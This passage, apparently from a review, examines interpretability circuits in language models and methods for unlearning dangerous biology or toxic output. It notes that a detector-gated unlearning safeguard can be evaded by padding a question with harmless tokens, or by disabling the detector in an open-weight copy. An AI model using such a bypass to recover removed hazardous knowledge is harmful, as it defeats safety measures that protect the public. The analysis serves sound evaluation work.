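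$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 90 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 30. The gap is 60 points. If removing any of the six circuits lowered accuracy by 90 points, the addition circuit would be highly necessary but its gap would be zero.

| Unit and scoring method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean gap, units set to zero | Mean gap, units set to averages |
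|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Components were consistent across the examples of a task but hardly specific to it, while neurons were specific but inconsistent. This pattern held for both scoring methods and both ways of removing units. However, part of the contrast follows from the sizes of the units.

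### How much overlap does a coarse unit force?

Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of units the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The circuits that EAP-IG found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Two random sets that each contain 10% of the components would overlap by about 0.05, by the same formula as for the string-editing circuits, $p/(2-p)$.

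That baseline is too low, because EAP-IG strongly favoured MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% of its components is 24 units. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the units in the circuits were MLP blocks. This is not very surprising, since each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, while a head is only one of eight in its layer.

If two circuits each contain 23 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least

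$$23 + 23 - 26 = 20$$

The lowest possible Jaccard index is therefore 20/26, or 0.77, however differently the model handles the two tasks. Choosing the blocks at random would give about 0.79. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the addition circuit had 23 components and shared an average of 20 with the other tasks' circuits, so this overlap is not evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

The same arithmetic affects consistency. If each example's circuit contained 24 randomly chosen blocks out of 26, every block would appear in about 92% of the circuits. All 26 would pass the 50% threshold, and reuse would be 100%. The 91% to 100% reuse measured for Gemma 2 2B therefore shows little more than that MLP blocks score higher than heads.

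The component circuits contain 23 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which also limits the removal tests. A model with only three MLP blocks left is unlikely to do anything well, whichever three remain, so the specificity gap would be close to zero even if some blocks were specialised. The random sets were supposed to contain the same mix of heads and blocks as the circuits they were compared with, but this is impossible here because only three blocks lie outside the circuits. The random sets must have contained fewer blocks, which probably makes the component circuits look more necessary than they are.

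Forced overlap explains only part of the overlap between circuits. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for the six tasks contained between 16 and all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Six random circuits of the same sizes would have about three blocks in common, but these had 14, out of a possible 16. Some blocks in this model seem to matter more than others across very different tasks.

The six circuits also shared three of Llama's 672 heads, far more than expected by chance. One directed 76% of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, which may be its default when there is nothing to retrieve. Another attended mainly to the prompt, especially to task-relevant words, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task. This head could be performing a general-purpose retrieval step, like the reusable operations in earlier studies of heads.

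Smaller sets of components give a fairer test. When limited to the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. The researchers also found the components that appeared in every example's circuit for one task, then removed those that did not belong to another task's circuit. Removing these components for addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the removal harmed unrelated tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

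### How specific are the neuron circuits?

Neuron circuits are too small for forced overlap to matter. In Gemma 2 2B they contained about 2,200 neurons on average, or 0.9% of the total, so two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005. The real circuits overlapped somewhat more than expected by chance. The addition circuit shared an average of 25 neurons with each of the others, compared with about nine expected from their sizes. Only ARC Easy and ARC Challenge overlapped heavily, with a Jaccard index between 0.35 and 0.56 depending on the model.

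The specificity gap doesn't adjust for circuit size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for the colour questions had nearly 6,900 neurons, while the other five averaged about 1,200, so removing it might do more damage simply because it is bigger. But the ARC Challenge circuit had only 173 neurons, compared with an average of about 2,600 for the others, and removing it still did more harm to ARC Challenge than removing the others did. The addition circuit was also smaller than average, so size can't explain the specificity of these two circuits.

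It is less clear what the ARC circuits are specific to. The corrupted prompts kept the question but reordered the answer options, so the correct letter changed. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so if the options come after the question, the activations on the question's words are identical in both prompts, and a unit with identical activations scores zero. These circuits should therefore mainly contain neurons that link the options to letters, and may leave out many that hold scientific knowledge. A "science circuit" found this way could be quite different from the neurons a developer would need to remove to make the model forget science.

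Two tasks did not fit the pattern. Removing the logic circuit hardly affected accuracy, but the models were not very good at the task to begin with. Gemma 2 2B got 51% of the test examples right, and guessing would have given 50%.

The indirect-object task is a more important exception, because the models always got it right. Removing its neuron circuit did not change their accuracy. One possible reason is that attention heads copy the name in this task, and a circuit of only MLP neurons excludes them. Another is that different names depend on different units. SAE features provide some evidence for the second explanation, because they describe the residual stream, which includes the heads' output.

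In Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 features that recurred across indirect-object examples also left accuracy at 100%. However, removing the highest-scoring features for each example reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. A circuit that includes only recurring features may therefore omit the part that produces the answer.

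### Are neurons really inconsistent?

Reuse of 3.9% is low but well above chance. If each example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, and reuse would be zero.

The low figure may also partly reflect the cut-off. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000, which may be far more than a simple task needs. If a few hundred neurons account for most of the model's performance on the task, the rest of each circuit will be neurons with small scores that vary from example to example. The removal test supports this, because removing the few neurons that did recur lowered accuracy more than removing random neurons did, and the difference was about half the model's original accuracy. But reuse also stayed low when the researchers kept only the top 1%, so the cut-off doesn't fully explain the low figure.

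Neurons may be inconsistent because they are specific to content as well as to tasks. Adding 47 and 63 could require neurons for those digits, while adding 12 and 35 requires others. A whole MLP block contains all of these neurons, along with neurons that serve other tasks, so it appears in the circuit for every sum and for many other tasks. This would produce the trade-off in the results, where larger units are more consistent within a task but less specific to it.

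Training may also make circuits vary more between examples. Li and Subramani examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a language model trained on about four trillion tokens. For each task, such as addition or logic, they counted the components that appeared in at least 95% of the circuits for individual examples. This reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67%, and stayed below 26% for most of the later training. But early in training the model was close to guessing on most of the tasks, so the early circuits may have been consistent without doing much to solve them.

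The study's results may also not apply to larger models or open-ended tasks. Its largest model has four billion parameters, and a much larger one might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. All the tasks have short, fixed answers. Writing an essay involves many different steps, so the neurons used for it could be much less consistent or specific than those used for addition.

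### Are SAE features better than neurons?

In Gemma 2 2B, SAE features did not combine the specificity of neurons with the consistency of components. Li and Subramani used SAEs with about 16,000 features for the residual stream after each of the model's 26 layers. They removed features by setting their activations to zero and left the SAEs' reconstruction errors in place.

| Unit, Gemma 2 2B with EAP-IG | Mean reuse | Mean units in a task's circuit | Mean gap, as a share of original accuracy |
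|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 2,242 | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 226 | 28.3% |

Features and neurons were about equally specific, and their gaps for individual tasks differed by at most eight percentage points. For both kinds of unit, removing a task's own circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of accuracy on the colour and ARC questions. Removing another task's circuit had a smaller but still substantial effect, eliminating 26% to 31% of accuracy on these tasks.

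Most of the difference in consistency came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The features for adding two numbers may be more general than the neurons, but it is hard to draw conclusions from one task. Splitting features more finely did not seem to matter much. SAEs with four times as many features gave similar reuse on the two other tasks with the highest scores, and slightly lower reuse on addition.

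At least part of the features' size advantage comes from how the researchers selected units. For each example, between 10,700 and 31,100 features differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, and the researchers kept 10% of those, or roughly 1,000 to 3,000, compared with 24,000 neurons. The feature circuits were therefore about ten times smaller before the researchers looked for the units that recurred. When they kept only the top 1% of neurons, the task circuits had about 300 neurons on average and were still specific. Comparing sets of the same size would show whether features are more efficient.

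The SAEs also failed to explain some of the variance in the activations on these prompts, from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. The removals left that part of the activations intact, so the measured harm to each task and the measured collateral damage may both be too low. Li and Subramani did not train SAEs for their other four models, so the similarity between neurons and features could be particular to Gemma 2 2B or to these SAEs.

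### Two methods, two circuits

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, two good methods should find similar circuits for that task. EAP-IG and RelP often found different ones. Their component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. For components, the choice of method therefore changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

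Forced overlap accounts for some of this, because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which makes all its circuits more alike. RelP selected more heads, and its component circuits for the two Gemma models had specificity gaps of about 13 points, compared with about 1 point for EAP-IG. In the Llama and Qwen models, the gaps were close to zero with either method. The conclusion that Gemma's components are not specific therefore depends partly on the use of EAP-IG.

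For neurons, by contrast, the task mattered more than the method. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.16, which is low but many times the overlap expected by chance. Circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped at all, apart from those for the two ARC sets. This is a good reason to take the neuron circuits' task specificity seriously.

Two methods can both be right even if the units they select overlap little, because a model may contain several sets of units that are each enough for a task. Arora and colleagues compared the methods on a benchmark that keeps only the selected parts of a model and measures how far its behaviour departs from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. For Llama 3.1, the average error was 0.08 with RelP, 0.10 with EAP-IG and 0.74 with randomly selected parts. Both methods can find circuits that work well, although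 Li and Subramani's results show that those circuits may contain different components.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with the simple gradient method on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Both methods selected mostly the same components as earlier manual studies, but on several tasks the EAP-IG circuits reproduced the model's behaviour more accurately. The circuits consisted of connections between components, so two circuits could contain the same heads but connect them differently, which makes overlap alone a poor way to judge whether a circuit is right.

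### Which numbers count as neurons?

Researchers often turned to SAEs because circuits made of neurons seemed to need too many units. Arora and colleagues found that much of the problem came from treating the coordinates of an MLP block's output as neurons, as earlier studies had done. They instead used the activations just before the down-projection, which writes the block's output into the residual stream.

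If a task in GPT-2 small depends on one neuron, a circuit of activations needs only that neuron. A circuit of the block's output coordinates could need hundreds of units to reproduce the same effect, because the neuron's output vector has 768 coordinates and most are probably nonzero. Each of those units would also carry contributions from the block's other 3,071 neurons.

To test this, the researchers used subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts and evaluated circuits of different sizes on 40 others. If $m(C)$ is the model's preference for the right verb when only circuit $C$ is intact and everything else is set to its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

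$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ means that no unit is left intact. A score of 1 means that the circuit works as well as the whole model. The researchers also computed the same ratio after removing the circuit and keeping everything else. They call this second score completeness, and it should be close to 0, so low completeness is good.

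With a version of integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs for the same performance, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. Switching to RelP closed that gap, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

The scores of individual units help explain the difference. Attributions for MLP activations varied much more, and a few neurons scored so highly that they could account for most of the effect. The most important MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the most important activations were spread through the network. These results fit the idea that neurons form a privileged basis, although they don't prove that the nonlinearity is the cause.

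The number of distinct neurons could be lower than 200, because Arora and colleagues treated the same neuron at two token positions as two units. In one of the agreement tasks, for example, a neuron that responds to plural subjects appeared in the circuit at three positions. Li and Subramani, by contrast, removed a neuron everywhere in the text.

Arora and colleagues also traced how a tuned version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions clearly related to the question. Some concerned Dallas or Texas, and others concerned capitals in general. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions about different cities, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's answer from the capital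 to the state.

The capital neuron helped with most of the questions in the set, which contradicts the idea that neurons are never consistent. A Texas neuron, by contrast, should matter only to questions about Texas. Average reuse across thousands of neurons can be very low even if a few of them perform the same important step every time.

None of this shows that the agreement or capital neurons are specific to their tasks, because the researchers did not test whether removing them affects unrelated abilities.

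### Why do neurons pass here and fail in tanh networks?

In Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks, removing sets of tanh neurons gave a double dissociation index of 0.00, and modules appeared only after a change of axes. The neurons in Li and Subramani's language models were specific without such a change, but the two studies differ in at least four ways.

| | Recurrent networks | Language models |
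|---|---|---|
| Nonlinearity | tanh or softplus | gated functions that are close to zero when a neuron is off |
| Number of neurons | 256 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| How researchers chose the neurons | by how much they varied in each task, or by training a permutation | by their estimated effect on the right answer |
| Comparison | the larger collateral drop within one pair of tasks | the average drop from five other tasks' circuits |

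The evidence is strongest for the nonlinearity. Saha and colleagues used the same number of neurons in their softplus and tanh networks, and chose and tested those neurons in the same way. The softplus neurons scored 0.59. Like softplus and unlike tanh, the activation functions in modern MLP blocks are close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so a neuron can be silent during one task and active during another.

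The number of neurons may matter too. Removing 26 neurons from a recurrent network takes away a tenth of its activations, while the average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B was less than a hundredth of the total. A large model also has more room for separate tasks to use separate neurons. But a large model isn't necessary for neurons to dissociate, since they did so in a network of 256 softplus neurons.

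Choosing neurons by variance could have made the tanh networks look worse than they are, because variance measures how a neuron responds, while EAP-IG and RelP estimate its effect on the answer. But the trained permutation did not rely on variance, and it raised the tanh score only to 0.08, so a better choice of neurons might not help much. Selecting tanh neurons with EAP-IG would show whether it does.

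Li and Subramani's test is also easier to pass. Suppose that removing a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy by 60 points, removing any of four other circuits lowers it by 10, and removing a fifth lowers it by 80. The average drop for the other circuits is 24 points, so the gap is 36. Yet removing the fifth circuit hurts the task more than removing its own, so this task and the fifth circuit's task show no double dissociation. An average gap of 29 points therefore does not mean that every pair of tasks would pass the stricter test. Addition and the colour questions might, but ARC Easy and ARC Challenge probably would not.

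Saha and colleagues found that reordering coordinates failed to separate syntax from semantics in GPT-2 XL, which seems to contradict the results for neurons in other language models. But their coordinates came from the model's next-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, rather than from inside an MLP block. Arora and colleagues' tests give a reason to expect different results from the two places. When they found circuits without paired prompts, the circuits needed considerably fewer units if those units were MLP activations than if they were coordinates of the residual stream or the MLP outputs.

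Even so, the neuron axes may not be the best ones for separating tasks in an MLP block. Removing another task's neurons still reduced Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by more than a quarter on several tasks. A further experiment could train a rotation of the same activations and remove subspaces with as many dimensions as the neuron circuits have neurons. This would show how much of the damage comes from the choice of axes and how much from computations the tasks share.

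## Which unit should be targeted when removing an ability?

Removing a circuit can harm performance on other tasks even if the circuit is specific to one task. A developer who wanted to release a model without its knowledge of dangerous viruses would need a method that does less damage to other abilities than removing circuits did in Gemma 2 2B.

A good removal meets three criteria. The model should lose the target ability, which means scoring about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, on multiple-choice questions with four options. It should lose little else. The ability should also stay lost when someone rewords the question or briefly retrains the model, because an ability that comes back was only hidden.

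Removing more of an ability usually does more damage to other abilities. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) gradually deleted neurons from OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, to remove its ability to write code. Accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 5%, and by 80% when accuracy on other text had fallen by 20%. A comparison between two units is therefore fair only if both deletions remove the same amount of the target ability or do the same damage to other abilities.

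### Gender features in a profession classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to remove gender information through SAE features and through neurons. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to decide from a biography whether the person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender alone. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

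Their method, SHIFT, first found the 67 SAE features with the largest estimated effects on the classifier's answers. The researchers inspected the texts on which each feature was most active and the words it made more likely, and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession. Some promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The researchers set all 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies.

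They also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because humans could make sense of almost none of them. Instead, they built a best-case baseline using gender labels from the test data, which SHIFT never had. They used these labels to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender, then replaced those neurons' activations with averages. They chose features the same way, but set their activations to zero.

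In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT (55 features chosen by people) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
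| Best-case removal of 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best-case removal of 55 features | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT more than tripled worst-group accuracy, and further training brought it close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The neurons did much worse, even though the researchers used the answers to choose them.

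However, the "best case" is not a true upper limit, because the best-case features led to lower worst-group accuracy than the features people chose. This is probably because the researchers selected the best-case features for their effect on gender accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy.

Removing equal numbers of units also puts neurons at a disadvantage. In the same paper's tests of subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Removing 55 neurons may not have been enough, since the classifier still relied heavily on gender afterwards. A fairer test would keep removing neurons until gender accuracy fell to 54%, and then compare profession accuracy.

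The neurons may also have been a poor choice. Marks and colleagues call any single coordinate a neuron, and their SAEs covered the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues found their much smaller circuits using activations inside the MLP block, so Marks and colleagues' experiment does not show that those neurons would fail.

The best argument for features here is that people could interpret them. The researchers found the gender signal without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, which is useful when nobody knows in advance what a model has wrongly learned. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes an automated score based on SHIFT. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that this score depends on how the experimenter trains the classifier, so scores from different set-ups may not be comparable.

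### Deleting neurons or whole heads

Pochinkov and Schoots compared removing coding ability by deleting neurons, single coordinates inside attention heads, and whole heads. They scored each neuron by its average activation on code relative to other text, the same kind of ratio Pochinkov and colleagues used on Mistral. They deleted the highest-scoring neurons in small steps and recalculated the scores after each step in case other parts had taken over. They repeated the experiment with the other two units.

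The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on other text. The test counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the model's ten most likely, and it excluded the 50 most common tokens.

| Unit deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 65.6 | 65.6 | 38.7 |
| Coordinates inside attention heads | 37.6 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
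| Whole attention heads | 15.1 | 15.1 | 18.9 |

Two of the three figures for OPT and Galactica are identical, which may be a copying error in the paper. But the units rank in the same order for Pythia, with whole heads doing much worse than both of the smaller units.

Whole heads probably did badly because each one mixes specialised and general coordinates. If 4 of a head's 64 coordinates matter mainly for code and the other 60 matter for all text, an experimenter who deletes single coordinates can delete only those 4, while deleting the head removes all 64. The head's score is an average over its coordinates, so it would also obscure the 4 that matter mainly for code.

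The problem should be worse for an MLP block, which contains thousands of neurons. The component circuits that Li and Subramani tested were indeed hardly specific to their tasks. A head could still be a good target for removing a general operation, such as copying repeated text, rather than one subject or task.

The advantage of MLP neurons over attention coordinates was large in OPT and Galactica but almost absent in Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout caused this difference, because OPT and Galactica were trained with it and Pythia was not. That would fit Lange and colleagues' finding that dropout raised modularity scores in small networks. But the models also differ in their training data and activation functions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

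Neurons did about as well as weights in two further comparisons. One tested ways to stop GPT-2 Large from writing toxic comments. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned the model on toxic text and then subtracted the resulting change from its original weights. This cut the share of toxic comments from 4.8% to 0.8% and raised perplexity by 0.5. Deleting 6.5% of the attention coordinates cut the share from 3.5% to 0.3% with the same rise in perplexity. The difference is too small to favour either unit, because each test used 1,000 comments and the starting rates differed for the same model.

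The other comparison involved removing the class "rocket" from an image classifier. Deleting neurons and shrinking selected weights both reduced accuracy on rockets to zero. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4% after deleting neurons and to 88.9% after shrinking weights.

Deleting neurons can also suddenly damage a model's other abilities. In Llama 2 7B, a first small deletion eliminated toxic comments and barely changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. After a second deletion of the same size, the MMLU score could fall to zero and the text became garbled. The model still wrote no comments above the toxicity threshold, so anyone who checked only for toxicity would have counted this as a success.

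### Removing dangerous biology with SAE features

SHIFT removed a classifier's reliance on gender, which is easier than removing knowledge from a language model. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) attempted the harder task with two small Gemma models. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone build a weapon, and kept only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses.

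One feature was active on text about evolution and natural selection, including the right answer to a question about bats and antibiotic resistance. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. The model switched to a wrong answer only when the researchers forced the feature to about −18 or lower on every token where it was active.

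A clean feature may be a poor target because it carries only part of the information. Other features may carry some of it, since SAEs often split a concept or absorb it into narrower features, and the SAE's error term may contain more. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a test that looks for these other features by checking which ones are active where the main one should be.

Suppose a model can answer a question only if a later layer receives at least 2 units of a virology signal, and the layer normally receives 10. The main virology feature supplies 4, narrower features supply 3, and the error term supplies 3. Setting the main feature to zero leaves 6 units, so the model can still answer, but setting it to −5 leaves only 1, so it can't.

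In a harmless text about vaccines, the main feature might supply 1 unit while nothing else contributes. Setting the feature to −5 would then change the total from 1 to −5, when setting it to zero would have been enough. The large negative value offsets what the main feature misses on dangerous questions, but it overshoots on harmless text. Projecting out the feature's direction would avoid the overshoot but could damage other features whose directions overlap with it.

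Later layers may also rebuild what an experimenter removes. Farrell and colleagues tested multiple features at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The words of the question are still in the residual stream after layer 3, so later layers could recover some of the removed information from them.

The researchers compared their approach with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes weights so that dangerous text produces distorted activations while other text produces the usual ones. Forcing 10 to 20 features to large negative values removed about as much biology knowledge as RMU. Compared with RMU, it did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text.

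It is also unclear whether the method worked by removing virology knowledge. As a control, the researchers kept the same features as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. This removed much less knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, so the original directions mattered in that model, but random directions worked just as well in the older Gemma 2B. In the older model, the chosen features seem to have served only to detect biology questions, and any large change to the activations was enough to make the model answer incorrectly.

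### Better results with the same kind of unit

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, used detection deliberately. Their method first measures how much of an input activates at least one of the chosen features. For an input $x$ of $T$ tokens, this share is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which a chosen feature is active}}{T}$$

If $\rho(x)$ is higher than for 95% of a sample of harmless text, the method sets all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. The researchers tested it on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and compared it with RMU and Farrell and colleagues' method. For each method, they reported the settings that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least about 99% of the model's accuracy on other subjects.

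| Method | What it changes | Dangerous biology | Other subjects | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 100% | 7.36 |
| RMU | Weights | 50.0% | 99.5% | 7.21 |
| Farrell and colleagues | Features, wherever they are active | 59.2% | 99.0% | 7.33 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Features, only on flagged inputs | 29.6% | 99.3% | 7.78 |

The percentages refer only to questions the original model answered correctly. Collateral damage was nearly equal, so they give a fairly good comparison of how much each method removed. Both feature methods act on features of the same layer, yet one removed far more knowledge than the other. The choice of features and of when to intervene evidently mattered a great deal, so one method's result is not enough to judge the unit it targets.

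A user might get past the detector by adding harmless text. If the chosen features are active on 30 tokens of a 100-token question, $\rho$ is 0.30. Adding 900 tokens on which they are never active lowers $\rho$ to 0.03, which may be below the threshold. The features would be unchanged, and the model could answer as before.

*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) objects more broadly that forcing features to new values while a model runs can distort its activations and leaves its weights unchanged. It instead uses SAE features to guide fine-tuning.

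In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) also combined features with weight tuning. They selected features that were much more active on papers about advanced virology than on other biology papers. They then fine-tuned the model to keep those features inactive on the virology papers, while keeping its activations on the other papers close to the originals. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Fluency is scored from 0 to 2 on the model's answers to open-ended prompts.

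| Model | Dangerous biology | Ordinary biology | All MMLU subjects | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed slightly more dangerous knowledge than RMU and did less damage on the other three tests. In Gemma 2 2B, RMU removed slightly more, but CRISP again preserved more ordinary biology (54.5% compared with 48.8%). The results suggest that features can help decide what to change even when the edit is to the weights, as it is in both methods. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using features, because CRISP's training also rewards coherent text about the subject.

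Image generation offers a cleaner comparison. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) describes an attempt to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from producing a particular person's face. The researchers applied the same kind of projection to SAE features and to the raw activations of the same layer, with the same prompts and strengths. Projecting the raw activations erased the target slightly better, while projecting the SAE features changed other images less and kept other people's faces closer to the originals. Part of that advantage could come from the weaker erasure. Increasing the strength of the SAE projection until both methods erased the target equally would show how much of the advantage remains.

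### Finding an ability does not tell you where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the seemingly obvious idea that a developer should find where a model stores a fact and then edit that place. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", until the model could no longer complete it. They then restored the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

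$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect would be 0.43, the fraction of the lost probability that was recovered. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

The researchers then edited the weights of one MLP layer at a time to replace the fact with a false one. The tracing effect barely helped predict how well an edit worked, although edits should have worked best in layers with a high tracing effect if location mattered. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, facts with a higher tracing effect were slightly harder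 to change.

A fact's location might matter more for erasing it than for replacing it, so the team also trained the model to give the right answer a low probability. The tracing effect was still almost useless. It explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation for any editing method or goal.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. This would explain why an edit can succeed far from where the model stores the fact. It also means that a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited part was a module for that fact. The original information may still be in the model and could reappear if later training undoes the override.

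The study covers short facts and whole layers, so a finer unit might give better guidance. But *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that the success of unlearning is not causally related to targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. Those methods are also hard to check, because testing one against another shows only whether the two agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing where the data will be stored before training the model on it, so researchers can measure how precisely an unlearning method targets those weights.

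### What researchers count as collateral damage

The studies used quite different tests of collateral damage, so their results are difficult to compare.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Main tests of collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | A classifier's reliance on gender | Accuracy on profession |
| Pochinkov and Schoots | Coding ability; toxic comments | Next-token accuracy on other text; perplexity and MMLU |
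| Farrell and colleagues | Dangerous biology | Four unrelated MMLU subjects; loss on web text |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Dangerous biology | Similar MMLU subjects; MT-Bench |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Dangerous biology; hacking knowledge | All of MMLU; ordinary biology or computer science; fluency and relevance of written answers |
| Hase and colleagues | Single facts | Answers about similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris |

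The choice of subjects matters because related abilities are usually harder to separate. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to remove Python while keeping other programming languages than to remove code while keeping ordinary text. Farrell and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues used MMLU questions from subjects such as history, geography and human ageing, so scores could stay near 100% even if the model had lost much of its ordinary biology knowledge. The test by Ashuach and colleagues is more demanding because it includes school and college biology.

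Most of the tests have fixed answers, but two studies also scored open-ended text for collateral damage. Ashuach and colleagues gave their models 100 prompts about general and dangerous topics, and another language model scored the answers. CRISP reduced Llama's accuracy on ordinary biology by only 3% of its original value but reduced fluency by 38%, so a developer who looked only at multiple-choice scores would have missed most of the damage.

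Muhamed and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that includes some writing and role-play. Their method raised the score from 7.36 to 7.78, which is odd because the method leaves unflagged inputs unchanged. They report a variance of 0.16 across five runs. If they mean variance literally, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the rise could easily be noise.

None of these studies reports a separate score for creative writing in its main results. A removal could therefore make a model's stories duller or more repetitive without affecting any of the scores above. Pochinkov and Schoots had models write comments freely, but scored the comments for toxicity, not quality.

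### Does the ability come back?

Researchers have tested the third requirement much less than the other two. Farrell and colleagues checked a mild form of rewording by changing the order of the answer options. Suppressing the evolution feature produced a wrong answer to the bat question in 19 of the 24 orders. For other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24, so testing only one order could be badly misleading.

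Pochinkov and Schoots expected deleting neurons to remove an ability more fundamentally than other methods do. Because of the resources required, they did not test whether retraining would restore it. Marks and colleagues retrained their classifier on data that rewarded the use of gender, and the classifier did not resume using gender. However, the gender features stayed switched off throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a model could relearn the signal with other units.

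Muhamed and colleagues report that their method resists relearning better than fine-tuning methods do. That protection depends on the detector, which anyone with a copy of the model could switch off to recover the original weights without retraining.

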